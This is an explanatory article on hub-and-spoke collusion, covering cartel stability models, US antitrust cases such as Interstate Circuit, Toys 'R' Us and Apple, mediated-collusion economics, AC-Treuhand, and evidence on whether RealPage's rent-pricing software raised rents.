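# Shared algorithmic intermediaries and tacit collusion among competitors

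## What is hub-and-spoke collusion?

Hub-and-spoke collusion occurs when competing firms restrain competition through a third party that deals with each of them separately. The third party may be a supplier, a retailer, a consultant or a computer program that recommends prices to several rivals. Lawyers call the third party the hub, the competitors the spokes, and the understanding among the competitors the rim. US courts have dealt with such arrangements since the 1930s. The subject has grown because landlords and hotels now take price recommendations from the same programs, and because rival AI companies, and possibly rival states, may come to rely on a shared evaluator, negotiator or coordinator.

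### Why sellers want a high price, and why they cheat on it

Suppose several firms in a town sell identical bags of cement. Each bag costs a firm $20 to supply, including a normal return for its owners. Any one firm could supply the whole town, and buyers purchase 100 − P bags a week when the price is P dollars.

| Price | Bags sold per week | Sellers' joint weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 80 | $0 |
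| $40 | 60 | $1,200 |
| $60 | 40 | $1,600 |
| $80 | 20 | $1,200 |

If the sellers act independently, a rival can undercut any price above $20 and take every customer, so the price falls to $20, the competitive price. A single firm that owned the whole market would charge $60, the monopoly price, because that maximizes its profit, (P − 20)(100 − P). A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, here anything over $20. At $60 the sellers gain $1,600 a week from their customers, but buyers also go without 40 bags that they valued at more than the cost of making them, a loss of $800 a week that no one receives as a gain. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, a review of the research on pricing algorithms, treats this lost output as the reason collusion does more harm than a mere transfer from buyers to sellers.

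Suppose two firms share the market at $60 and earn $800 each. A firm that drops its price to $59 sells 41 bags at a margin of $39 and makes $1,599, nearly double, while the other sells nothing. With ten firms, each earns $160 at the shared price, and the same cut raises a firm's profit about tenfold. No US court will enforce a cartel contract, so mainly the fear of retaliation can hold the price up. Economists often study a simple threat called the grim trigger, in which every seller charges $60 as long as all the others have done so, and after a single cut everyone charges cost permanently.

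Whether the threat works depends on how much a firm cares about later profit. Let M be the weekly monopoly profit, n the number of equal sellers, and δ the discount factor, meaning the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on profit one period later relative to profit now. A firm that keeps to the high price expects

M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n + … = (M/n) / (1 − δ).

A firm that cheats takes almost all of M this week and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the price is therefore worthwhile when (M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M. Dividing by M and rearranging gives 1 − δ ≤ 1/n, or

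δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. If δ is 0.8, each of two cement sellers values the stream of profit from not cheating at $800/0.2 = $4,000, well above the $1,600 from cheating. Each of ten sellers values it at only $160/0.2 = $800, so each cheats to get the $1,600.

A "period" in this formula is the time rivals need to notice a price cut and respond. At an interest rate of 10% a year, profit a year away has a weight of about 0.91, which is just enough to sustain collusion among eleven sellers. If the sellers notice cheating within a week, the weight is about 0.998, which is enough for more than five hundred. Most cartels therefore probably break down for reasons other than impatience. The formula also assumes that every seller sees every price, that nobody mistakes a slump in demand for a rival's cheating, and that all the sellers have the same price in mind.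 The inequality is identical for a target of $30 or $45, because a lower target reduces the rewards for loyalty and cheating in the same proportion, and charging $20 every week is also stable. The sellers therefore still need a way to settle on one price.

### What US law forbids

Rivals collude explicitly when they communicate and agree to restrain competition, and tacitly when they restrain it without an agreement, through mutual expectation and the threat of retaliation. Dorner gives the example of two firms that each decide separately to answer any price cut with a deeper one. Once both understand the pattern, neither gains by cutting its price.

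Tacit collusion is hard to recognise from outside because sellers in competitive markets also respond to price cuts with price cuts. Dorner considers costly punishment a stronger sign, where a firm punishes a rival by pricing below the level that would be most profitable for it at that moment. But the absence of such punishment does not rule out collusion, since ordinary undercutting may be enough to deter rivals from cutting prices.

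US law draws its line between the explicit and the tacit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, and courts read the three nouns as a single requirement, an agreement. Dorner quotes two well-known judges on the point. Richard Posner wrote that section 1 "does not require sellers to compete"; it only forbids them to agree not to. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, gave the practical reason in 1988: a court that banned interdependent pricing would have to order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react, and nobody knows how to write such an order. So two cement firms that settle on $60 over lunch break the law, and two that arrive at $60 by watching each other's price boards do not, although the buyer pays the same. (Judges do sometimes speak of a "tacit agreement".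 They mean a real agreement that nobody put into words, which is a different thing from the economist's tacit collusion.)

Conspirators seldom leave a signed document, so in most cases the court must infer the agreement from other evidence. In *United States v. Apple, Inc.* (2015), a case about e-book prices, Judge Debra Ann Livingston of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, summarised the rules of proof. Parallel conduct, where several rivals do the same thing, is not enough by itself, because it may come from coincidence, a common cause such as higher fuel prices, or firms reacting to one another without any agreement. A plaintiff must also show "plus factors", which are further evidence from which a court may infer an agreement. The usual ones are a common motive to conspire, conduct against each firm's apparent self-interest, and an unusual amount of communication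 among the firms. The evidence must tend to exclude independent action, but the plaintiff need only show that conspiracy is the more likely explanation.

Self-interest is hard to interpret as evidence in pricing cases. A cement seller that holds its price at $60 under purely tacit collusion also forgoes $1,599 this week, because it trusts the others to hold too. Its sacrifice is good evidence that it relied on its rivals, but much weaker evidence that it had agreed to anything with them.

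The legal test also depends on whether an agreement is horizontal or vertical. A horizontal agreement is between competitors at the same level of a market, such as two publishers, while a vertical agreement is between firms at different levels, such as a publisher and a bookshop. With limited exceptions, horizontal price-fixing is illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns it without studying its effects. Courts judge vertical price agreements under the rule of reason, which means they examine an agreement's effect on the market and condemn it only if it restrains trade unreasonably.

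A hub-and-spoke case involves a vertical agreement between the hub and each spoke, often lawful on its own, and a horizontal agreement among the spokes, called the rim. The plaintiff must also prove the rim, because without it there is only a set of similar contracts. According to the Second Circuit, the spokes often form this horizontal agreement because they would not have accepted the hub's terms without understanding that their competitors were accepting them too.

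### Interstate Circuit, Toys "R" Us and Apple

The first leading case concerned cinema tickets in Texas. Interstate Circuit owned nearly all the first-run theatres in six cities. In July 1934 its manager, R. J. O'Donnell, wrote to eight film distributors that supplied about 75% of the first-class feature films shown in the United States. He said Interstate would keep showing their best films at top prices only if they stopped later-run theatres from showing those films for less than 25 cents in the evening or as part of a double bill. Most of the independent theatres described at trial charged 15 cents or less. The distributors imposed both restrictions in four cities, with one exception the Supreme Court considered immaterial, but declined to impose them in the Rio Grande Valley.

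No one produced evidence of a conversation between the distributors, but the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939) inferred an agreement from the circumstances. O'Donnell had listed all eight distributors at the top of every letter, so each knew that the others were considering the same demand. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business from independent theaters, but all of them stood to profit if they complied together. The change departed radically from the trade's usual practice, yet the distributors chose the same four cities for it. At trial, they called local managers to deny any agreement but did not call the senior officials who would have known.

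Justice Stone went further, writing that even without an agreement among the distributors, it was enough that they knew "concerted action was contemplated and invited" and joined in. Read broadly, that sentence nearly eliminates the need for a separate rim, and it is the part of the ruling that bears most directly on software.

In the Toys "R" Us case, the retailer was the go-between and carried messages between competing toy manufacturers itself. Toys "R" Us sold about a fifth of all toys in the United States at an average markup of 30%, and from the late 1980s warehouse clubs such as Costco undercut it with a markup of around 9%. From 1992, the chain pressed manufacturers to sell the clubs only special items and packs that shoppers could not compare with its own stock. According to FindLaw's *Toys “R” Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the text of an August 2000 opinion by the federal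 appeals court in Chicago, the manufacturers did not want to do this because they had been trying to depend less on Toys "R" Us and each feared losing business to rivals that kept selling to the clubs. At least seven, including Mattel and Hasbro, agreed on condition that their competitors did the same. A Toys "R" Us executive testified that he had passed the message "I'll stop if they stop" from one manufacturer to another. The chain then served as the clearinghouse for complaints about breaches.

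Toy sales at Costco, one of the clubs, grew by 51% between 1991 and 1993 but fell by 1.6% once the boycott took hold, even as its overall sales rose by 19.5%. The court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding of a horizontal boycott, which is illegal per se. Because it was reviewing an agency's decision, the court asked only whether the evidence could support the finding. It conceded that some of the evidence fitted the chain's account, in which each manufacturer gave in separately to its biggest customer. One commissioner had thought the evidence of a horizontal agreement was too weak.

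Apple's case shows how the terms of a contract can be evidence of a rim, the agreement among the competitors themselves. In late 2009 Amazon had about 90% of e-book sales and sold new releases and bestsellers at $9.99, a price that publishers feared would become permanent. Apple, about to launch the iPad, offered the six largest US publishers contracts under which the publisher would set the retail price up to a cap and Apple would keep 30%. A most-favoured-nation clause required the publisher to match, in Apple's store, any lower price offered elsewhere.

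For a new hardcover with a list price of $25, Amazon paid the publisher about $12.50 for the e-book under the old system. Under Apple's cap of $12.99, the publisher would get roughly $9, or $8.75 by the court's figure. If Amazon kept charging $9.99, the clause would lower Apple's price to $9.99 too, and the publisher would get only about $7. The contract therefore made sense only if the publisher could take control of prices away from Amazon, which no publisher could do alone.

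There was also more direct evidence. Penguin's chief executive would join only if four other publishers did, Apple kept each publisher informed of how many had signed, and the heads of five publishers telephoned one another 34 times in three days. All five then moved Amazon to the new terms. The government's expert found that their average e-book price rose 23.9% within a year, and the price of their bestsellers rose 40.4%. Random House, which had stayed out, hardly changed its prices for new releases and bestsellers in the first five months. Apple's experts replied that average e-book prices across the market fell over two years, but they had not controlled for all the other changes in a young market.

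The appeals court held Apple liable per se along with the publishers, so a hub can be liable per se even though it operates at a different level of the market. Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, accepted that Apple had organised the conspiracy but argued that the per se rule should not apply to a vertical organiser that needed the arrangement to enter the market.

### The puzzle that software poses

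In all three cases, the hub's offer was bad for any firm that accepted it alone, so someone had to reassure each spoke by telling it what the others would do. Those communications left evidence: a list of addressees, an executive's testimony, and telephone records.

Suppose ten cement sellers each subscribe to the same pricing program. Each seller enters its sales and costs, and the program returns a recommended price. A seller might well subscribe for reasons unrelated to its rivals, because the program forecasts demand better than its own staff can. If the program recommends $60 to all ten and they mostly comply, they have a common price, which the cartel formula left open, without having spoken to one another. The program, as the hub, can provide the coordination that an agreement used to provide. A court that looks for the rim may find ten sensible contracts and some parallel conduct.

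One way for plaintiffs to get around this is to rely on Justice Stone's sentence. A seller that knows its rivals use the program, and knows that it works by raising everyone's price, has arguably accepted an invitation to act in concert. But a shared program can also be innocent. Sellers can use better forecasts to raise prices when demand is strong and lower them when it is weak, without restraining anyone, and a rule that treated shared software as an agreement would cover that use too. In 2021, Dorner thought it was too early to change the law for self-learning algorithms that collude by themselves, but that hub-and-spoke arrangements run through a central pricing algorithm might already warrant legislation. Meanwhile, courts have had to apply the old tests, including in the litigation over RealPage's rent software and in a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels. A trial judge dismissed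 the casino suit for lack of a rim, but a federal appeals court revived it on July 29, 2026 (Mondaq, 2026).

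## What can a shared intermediary do that rivals cannot do alone?

Ten cement sellers trying to hold a price of $60 face several problems. Each seller sees only its own sales, so one whose orders fall cannot tell whether demand has slumped or a rival is giving secret discounts. When fuel gets more expensive, one seller has to raise its price first, and it loses customers until the rest follow. If a seller cheats, the others must notice, identify the cheater and act against it together.

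An intermediary that serves all ten can help with each of these. It can pool their figures to show that every seller's orders fell by 15% in the same month, which points to a slump, so nobody starts a price war by mistake. Dorner similarly expects AI to be useful to cartels, because better estimates of the demand that rivals face would keep a cartel from punishing innocent members. The intermediary can also name a target price and change it for everyone on the same morning.

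### Catching cheats and punishing them

The condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n assumes that rivals answer a price cut one period after it happens. Suppose they need T periods instead. A cheat then collects the whole monopoly profit M in each of those periods, which is worth

M + δM + … + δᵀ⁻¹M = M(1 − δᵀ) / (1 − δ).

Loyalty is still worth (M/n) / (1 − δ). Keeping to the price is therefore worthwhile when 1/n ≥ 1 − δᵀ, or

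δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With ten sellers, the right-hand side is 0.9. If the discount factor is 0.98 a month, 0.98⁵ is about 0.904 and 0.98⁶ is about 0.886, so the cartel holds if its members respond to cheating within five months but fails if they take six. The longest delay the cartel can survive falls quickly as the number of sellers grows.

| Equal sellers | Longest delay the cartel survives, at 0.98 a month |
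|---|---|
| 2 | 34 months |
| 5 | 11 months |
| 10 | 5 months |
| 20 | 2 months |

These figures are illustrative. A monthly factor of 0.98 implies an interest rate of about 27% a year. At 10% a year, ten sellers could tolerate a delay of 13 months. The formula also assumes that the cheat serves the entire market during the delay without its nine rivals noticing that they have no customers. A real cheat takes a few orders at a time, which earns it less but also makes it harder to catch. Delay is a serious problem mainly in wholesale trade, where buyers negotiate private discounts off the list price and a seller may learn only that it lost an order.

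An intermediary can shorten the delay by checking the members' books. According to *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018), the industry groups and accounting firms that supported the European vitamins, plasterboard and citric acid cartels audited members to make sure they reported their sales truthfully. A pricing program connected to its clients' sales records receives the same figures every day without anyone reporting them.

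Rivals may also need an organiser to punish cheating. If each cement seller can supply only slightly more than it does now, a single seller that cuts its price takes few customers from the cheat, so the threat works only if all nine cut their prices together. All nine, including those that lost nothing, must therefore learn that someone has cheated. Toys "R" Us passed on this kind of information as the toy manufacturers' clearinghouse for complaints.

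### One agent for all the sellers

An intermediary can go further and make decisions for its clients. The classic analysis is Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion* (1985). In their model, competing firms hand some of their marketing to an agent. Each firm separately picks its agent, sets its own price and decides how to pay the agent. Even so, there is an equilibrium in which every choice, including prices, is the one a single owner of all the firms would make. In this equilibrium, each firm charges the collusive price and pays the common agent by commission.

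An extreme kind of commission shows why this can happen. Suppose firms A and B give the agent their full profit margin on every sale, and the agent pays each of them a fixed sum for the right to sell. If p is a firm's price, c its unit cost, q its sales and F the fixed sum, the agent earns

(p_A − c_A)q_A + (p_B − c_B)q_B − F_A − F_B,

which is the firms' joint profit minus two constants. The agent therefore does best by maximising joint profit. Take an advertising campaign that costs $100, adds $300 to the margin on A's sales and removes $250 from B's, because most of the new customers come from B. An agent that worked only for A would run it and gain $200. The common agent would lose $50 and leaves it alone.

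The same reasoning applies to A's own price. Suppose a price cut would add $400 to the margin on A's sales and take $500 from the margin on B's. The agent keeps both margins and pays A a fixed sum for the right to sell A's product. Because the cut would lower the agent's income by $100, the agent would offer A $100 less. A therefore keeps its price high out of self-interest, without ever having spoken to B.

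The result depends heavily on how the clients pay. An agent that takes an equal percentage of each client's profit gains from higher joint profit. An agent that sets the cement price for a percentage of revenue would choose $50 rather than $60, because revenue, P(100 − P), is largest at $50. That is still well above the competitive price of $20. A flat monthly fee gives the agent no direct reason to care about the price. The agent must also be able to bear the risk of bad months, and each firm must prefer the common agent to hiring its own and undercutting the rest. Bernheim and Whinston exhibit one equilibrium, but firms will not necessarily reach it. In *Common Agency* (1986), they extended the analysis to any group of risk-neutral parties that separately try to influence one agent. They found that such a group always gets the agent's action at the lowest total cost, but that separate incentives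 lead to the right action only under a further condition.

People are also reluctant to hand over pricing decisions completely. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a laboratory market in which between 45% and 86% of participants chose to use a pricing algorithm, depending on the treatment and the round. More participants adopted it when they could override its price than when it set the price for them, and adoption fell as they gained experience. There was only limited evidence that the algorithm helped them collude.

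### Why a hub may keep its clients in the dark

Textbooks and the US merger guidelines hold that cartels benefit when sellers can see one another's prices and sales, because this helps them detect cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky accept this but add that information has two other effects. It helps a cartel fit its price to current demand, which also favours collusion. But it also helps each member work out when and where cheating would be most profitable, and this can outweigh both benefits to the cartel.

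In an old story, two sellers in a park must each load a cart with either ice cream, which sells on sunny days, or umbrellas, which sell when it rains. If neither knows the weather, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects half the monopoly profit. If a forecaster tells them the weather before they load, both bring whatever will sell and split a smaller profit.

The example closest to a hub has two sellers and two markets. Seller A serves the north and seller B serves the south. A earns $10,000 a week if it charges a high price and $3,000 if it charges a low one. B earns $5,000 a week in the south. It could also sell in the north, where its costs are $1,000 higher, and make about $9,000 if A's price is high or $2,000 if it is low. Both sellers have a weekly discount factor of 0.5, so a steady stream of future profit is worth one week's profit (0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1).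 Any breach starts a price war that eliminates all later profit.

Suppose first that everyone sees all past prices. If B expects a high price in the north, it will enter that market, because the $9,000 it gains now exceeds the $5,000 that its future at home is worth. A will not keep charging the low price every week either, because switching to the high price would gain it $7,000 and cost it a future worth only $3,000. Random prices do not help, because B stays out only if it thinks the chance of a high price is at most 5/9. That limits A's expected profit to about $6,900 a week, which is less than the $7,000 A gains by cheating.

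Suppose B sees only its own sales, while a hub sees everything. The hub tosses a coin at the start and tells only A whether to charge the high price in odd or even weeks. B never knows whether a week is high-price or low-price, so it expects only $4,500 from invading A's market and stays in its own. In a low-price week, A expects $10,000 the next week, $3,000 the week after and so on, which is worth about $7,700 to it now, so it follows the hub's instruction. The arrangement would collapse if B saw even one week's price, because B would then know when to invade.

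The numbers above are for a simplified version with two possible prices. When Sugaya and Wolitzky let sellers choose any price, they prove the result only for discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, a very narrow range in which firms are very impatient. They chose to keep the proof simple rather than cover a wider range, and they show that one of the two firms can be much more patient if the markets differ in size. Still, the example shows that secrecy can help but gives little evidence of how often it does.

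Their main result, which is more robust, concerns cartels in which each member keeps to a home market where it has the lowest costs. Each member knows the demand in its own market and notices at once if a rival enters, so its rivals' sales figures only help it decide which markets to invade and at what price. In one example there are ten firms, selling away from home costs 1 more per unit, and demand in each market is either 3 or 4 units less the price. If demand has a 90% chance of staying the same, a firm that sees only the industry's total sales can gain about 10.4 by invading the other markets, while a firm that sees every rival's prices and sales can gain about 12.7. The discount factor needed to prevent the invasion therefore rises from roughly 0.79 to 0.82. If firms can enter a rival's market unnoticed, however, sharing some information becomes useful again, and in another of their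 examples the cartel does best by sharing moderately precise information.

Secrecy has a simpler benefit in bid-rigging, where hiding the winning bid from the losers can raise the cartel's profit. Suppose a road repair costs any contractor $60,000, a cartel has chosen the winner, and a member that cheats loses future profit worth $20,000. If the losers know the winning bid, it cannot exceed $80,000 without making it worthwhile to undercut, so the winner makes at most $20,000. Now suppose a go-between tells the losers to bid just over $100,000 and tosses a coin to decide whether to tell the winner, privately, to bid $80,000 or $100,000. A loser that bids just under $80,000 makes at most $20,000, and one that bids just under $100,000 wins only half the time, for an average profit of about $20,000. A winner told to bid $80,000 could also gain about $20,000 by raising its bid. None of these gains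 exceeds the penalty for cheating, and the winner's average profit rises to $30,000.

A cartel can benefit when its members are unsure what the others will do. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2026) applies this idea to the records of a real bidding ring and estimates that a secret, randomised winning bid may raise profits by about 56%. That figure comes from a model fitted to the ring's bids, not from a before-and-after comparison. *Mediated Collusion* (Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2024) belongs to the same line of work.

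Several European cartels took steps to keep members' figures private from one another. Producers of isostatic graphite, a material for electrodes and semiconductors, passed around a calculator at their Italian meetings. Each typed in its own sales, and everyone saw only the total. Plasterboard makers sent their figures in confidence to an independent consultant, who returned the sum so that each could work out only its own market share. The copper plumbing tube cartel began with a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries and later moved to a statistical bureau that reported only totals. These firms were already breaking the law, so they probably didn't keep the figures private in order to comply with it.

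Sugaya and Wolitzky think their model may explain this, and they point out that copper and graphite producers also divided markets. But they admit a simpler explanation, that firms are more willing to report honest figures if their rivals will not see them, and none of the correlations they report is statistically significant. A firmer lesson for investigators is that a cartel may not need to share much data, although, as Wolitzky told MIT News, firms accused of price-fixing can defend themselves by saying they shared little.

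A hub can also hide the state of demand from its clients. Suppose two cement sellers have a weekly discount factor of 0.5. Buyers purchase 100 − P bags in slow weeks, as before, and 140 − P in busy weeks, which are equally common. A monopolist would charge $60 in slow weeks for a profit of $1,600, and $80 in busy weeks for $3,600. If both sellers know which kind of week it is, they cannot sustain the $80 price. A seller that undercuts gains its rival's half of that week's profit and loses its own future profits, which are worth half of an average week's profit. Undercutting therefore pays in any week whose profit is above the average, so every week must yield the same profit, and a slow week yields at most $1,600. To remove the temptation to undercut, the sellers have to lower their busy-week price to about $35.

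Now suppose only the hub knows whether demand is high or low, and it recommends $70 every week without telling the sellers which it is. The sellers expect an average profit of $2,500, and because they can't tell busy weeks from slow ones, neither gains by undercutting. Buyers pay $10 more in slow weeks and about $35 more in busy ones.

In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) work out the best policy for such a hub when demand can take any value in a range. When demand is below some cutoff, the hub reveals it and recommends the monopoly price. When demand is above the cutoff, the hub reveals only that fact and recommends a single price. Prices therefore move in slumps and stay rigid in booms, and at every level of demand they are higher than if the sellers could see demand themselves. Under this policy, better forecasts hurt consumers whenever they would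 hurt a monopolist's customers. If products differ, however, the hub may do better to hide only middling demand. Sugaya and Wolitzky also cite a 2025 model by Harrington and Ortner in which firms' individual ups and downs cancel out across the industry, and full disclosure is best for the firms.

### A developer with its own interests

The hubs in these models aim to maximise their clients' joint profit, but a company that sells pricing software wants to maximise its own profit, and the two aims can conflict. Joseph Harrington, an economist at the Wharton School, studied such a company in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022). The company's software lets a firm adjust its price as demand changes, and each firm decides independently whether to buy it.

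A firm will pay at most the difference between its profits with and without the software. If a program raised every client's profit from $100 to $130 by keeping prices high, a firm that refused it could price slightly below the others and earn $125, so nobody would pay more than $5. If a different program only forecast demand, raising a client's profit to $115 and leaving a firm without it at $100, the developer could charge $15. The developer would therefore earn more from the forecasting program, even though the cartel program is more profitable for the industry. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge this as a reason their model may not fit a company such as RealPage.

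In Harrington's model, outsourcing lowers consumer welfare and raises the industry's profit because prices follow demand more closely. The effect is larger when the firms' products are closer substitutes. Outsourcing does not reduce competition in the model, so the harm does not come from a cartel-like rise in the general level of prices.

Buyers can lose even when competition is no weaker and the average price stays the same, as the slow and busy weeks above show. Suppose that cement costs $40 every week. Buyers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, then averages $3,400 a week, and the sellers earn $1,600. If the price is instead $30 in slow weeks and $50 in busy ones, the average is still $40, but the buyers' surplus falls to $3,250 and the sellers' profit rises to $1,700. Buyers lose because the price is higher in the weeks when they want the most cement.

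In an earlier working paper, *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, Harrington (2020) described a similar effect in harsher terms, calling the effect of third-party development anticompetitive even when only one firm adopts the software, and stronger when more do. Shared software can harm consumers without any collusion, so such harm is poor evidence of a cartel. For the legal question, Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, instead examines firms' decisions to adopt the software.

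The developer's incentives therefore depend on how it earns its money and how firms sign up. The argument about fees assumes that firms choose separately and that the developer profits only from its sales to them. If the developer takes a share of its clients' profits, or if clients sign up on condition that their rivals do too, its interests move closer to those of Bernheim and Whinston's agent.

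### AC-Treuhand

Human intermediaries were common in the cartels that the European Commission punished between 2000 and 2005. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a count of 22 decisions on major industrial cartels. Of the 19 cartels that divided up customers, territories or market shares, 11 used an outside facilitator. None of the three that did not divide the market used one.

The best-known facilitator was AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm that served makers of industrial chemicals and did most of the jobs a hub can do. Sugaya and Wolitzky recount that it gave its clients competitively sensitive information and recommended both prices and a division of the market. According to *Information exchange in cartels*, it also audited the sales figures that members reported, so a member could not easily hide extra sales.

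It is harder to say how much difference AC-Treuhand made, because chemical companies also colluded without it. The economist Leslie Marx looked at nine European chemical firms that took part, in various combinations, in seven cartels, three of which AC-Treuhand helped. Two of those three divided up both territories and individual customers. Of the other four, three divided territories but only one divided customers. This pattern is consistent with AC-Treuhand making more detailed agreements possible, but seven cartels are far too few to show that it did, and firms with more complicated agreements may have been more likely to hire a consultant.

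In 2015, the EU Court of Justice held AC-Treuhand liable for its part in the cartels, although the firm neither made nor sold the chemicals, much as the Second Circuit held Apple liable.

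## How did RealPage's rent software work, and did it raise rents?

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that landlords use to manage apartment buildings and set rents. The US government accused it of collecting rival landlords' confidential figures and steering their rents, which is part of what AC-Treuhand did for chemical makers. According to the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage on August 23, 2024, and added six large landlords to the case on January 7, 2025. The plaintiffs also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software. RealPage asked the court to dismiss the case and later settled, so no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

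RealPage has owned three pricing programs. It already sold YieldStar when it bought a competing program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in December 2017. In 2020 it introduced AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which the government says is built on code similar to YieldStar's. By RealPage's figures, YieldStar and AIRM recommend rents for 6.7% of rental homes in US metropolitan areas, and LRO for another 3.7%. The economists Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, put the total at about 4.2 million homes.

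### One apartment's rent

A landlord's management software holds each apartment's rent and lease dates, and the number of similar apartments standing empty. The Justice Department alleged that landlords agreed to share such records through RealPage, which used them to recommend rents to their competitors too. By its account, YieldStar and AIRM drew on transaction data from the management software of competing buildings, while LRO needed less of it. This data is more informative than advertised rents, because a landlord who advertises an apartment at $1,600 may have signed the last tenant at $1,500.

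RealPage says its software calculates rents in two steps. It first uses the building's own rents and vacancies to decide whether the rent should rise, fall or stay the same. It then uses anonymised rents, pooled from many sources, to estimate how strongly renters react to price, which determines the size of the change. RealPage also says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than competitors' rents, and that the software does not simply match nearby rents.

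Economists call renters' reaction to price the elasticity of demand, and a great deal depends on whose elasticity the program uses. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3.26% of its tenants. If all the apartment buildings in their data raised rents by 1% together, they would lose only about 1.30%, because tenants would have fewer cheap places to go. A landlord's profit is highest when

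(p − c)/p = 1/ε,

where p is the rent, c the cost of letting one more apartment, and ε the elasticity without its minus sign. If c is $1,100, a building that prices for itself should charge about $1,587. Now suppose that a fifth of the market uses the same program, and that this group's elasticity lies a fifth of the way between the two estimates, at about 2.87. A program that maximised the group's joint profit would recommend about $1,689.

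Calder-Wang and Kim could not tell from public information which elasticity RealPage uses. They add that a program could recommend the higher rent by mistake. Rents and occupancy both tend to rise when demand is strong, so a crude comparison of the two makes renters look less sensitive to price than they are, and a program that relied on it would set rents too high.

The recommended rent then appears on the manager's screen, which in one RealPage presentation offered two choices, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates". RealPage says that landlords may follow, change or ignore its recommendations, but the Justice Department alleged that it made refusal difficult. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), a White House analysis by the Council of Economic Advisers, repeated the department's allegations that RealPage pushed clients to switch on auto-accept, which approves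 recommendations automatically, and that a manager who wanted to reject a recommendation from AIRM had to give a business reason separately for each floor plan. The department also alleged that RealPage's pricing advisers reviewed requests to reject recommendations and could take a disagreement to the manager's superior.

Other features allegedly limited price cuts. For example, if a program let the rent rise by 5% in one step but fall by only 2%, the $1,600 apartment could go up to $1,680 but down only to $1,568, no matter how many apartments were empty.

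Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of RealPage's recommendations. That could be because RealPage made refusal a nuisance or because its recommendations were good. The council argued that high prices can last if rejecting them is burdensome, which is plausible, since a cartel member that has to justify every discount will probably offer fewer of them. But a manager who refuses one recommendation in ten can still undercut the neighbours. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) reports that the court hearing the renters' own lawsuit applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, partly because landlords had not fully delegated their prices to the algorithm and nothing enforced the prices it recommended.

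### Better forecasts or joint pricing?

Higher rents in buildings that use the software could come from coordination or, in a boom, from better forecasts alone, as in Harrington's model of outsourced pricing. Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate the two explanations using yearly rents and occupancy rates in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, their data covered about 37,000 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies used which program and when they started.

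They first compared users of the software with non-users in buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. During the recession of 2008–2010, users charged lower rents and filled more apartments. During the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Landlords who were coordinating would have no reason to charge less than non-users in a recession, so the recession result is strong evidence that the software helps landlords respond to demand. The recovery result could come from either better forecasts or coordination.

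Next, they compared neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area. In a boom, landlords without the software are slow to raise rents, so they draw tenants away from other buildings. If the software only helps each landlord respond to the market, then as more landlords adopt it and raise rents, existing users should be able to charge more and fill more apartments. In a recession, both rents and occupancy should fall as the software spreads. If the software instead coordinates its users, a larger group can raise rents further and will accept more vacancies in return. The data fit coordination better. Where more buildings used the same program, users charged more and had more vacancies, while the share using the other program made no significant difference. But running costs may also have risen in the neighbourhoods where the software spread, which would produce the same pattern.

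To deal with this problem, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand in ten cities. They used these estimates to calculate the markup over cost that each building's owner would charge to maximise their own profit, and the markup they would charge if everyone on the same program maximised their joint profit. Subtracting either markup from the actual rent gives an estimate of the building's cost. If the model behind that markup is right, the estimated cost should not depend on things that affect only markups, such as the number of similar buildings nearby.

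Suppose two buildings cost the same to run, but one is surrounded by similar buildings that use the same rent software as it does, and it charges $40 more than independent pricing can explain. A model that assumes independent pricing has to treat the $40 as a cost. If its cost estimates are repeatedly higher for buildings in this position, the model is probably wrong.

Between 2009 and 2017, joint pricing among each program's clients fitted the data better than independent pricing. The test statistic was 2.93 for RealPage's clients and 2.67 for LRO's, and values above 1.96 are statistically significant. There was no significant evidence that the two groups coordinated with each other. In 2018 and 2019, after RealPage bought LRO, the evidence for full coordination among all its clients was also not significant (1.48), although partial coordination still fitted the data better than none.

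Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added $25 a month to the average user's markup in 2019. That is less than 2% of the average rent in the ten cities, $1,431. Over 4.2 million apartments, it comes to $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year, although their paper gives $1.5 billion. In slides for a February 2026 Federal Trade Commission conference, they gave $53 as their main figure instead. They calculated it by assuming that RealPage coordinates the clients of both programs as one group, which their test did not confirm. They also warn in the slides that the results are not forensic evidence of collusion or price-fixing.

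### The White House estimate

The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination through RealPage's software cost renters an average of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, in buildings that used it in 2023, and $3.8 billion nationwide. The council assumed that landlords coordinated, citing Calder-Wang and Kim, rather than testing whether they did. It then calculated how much this would raise rents, so its estimate is not independent of theirs.

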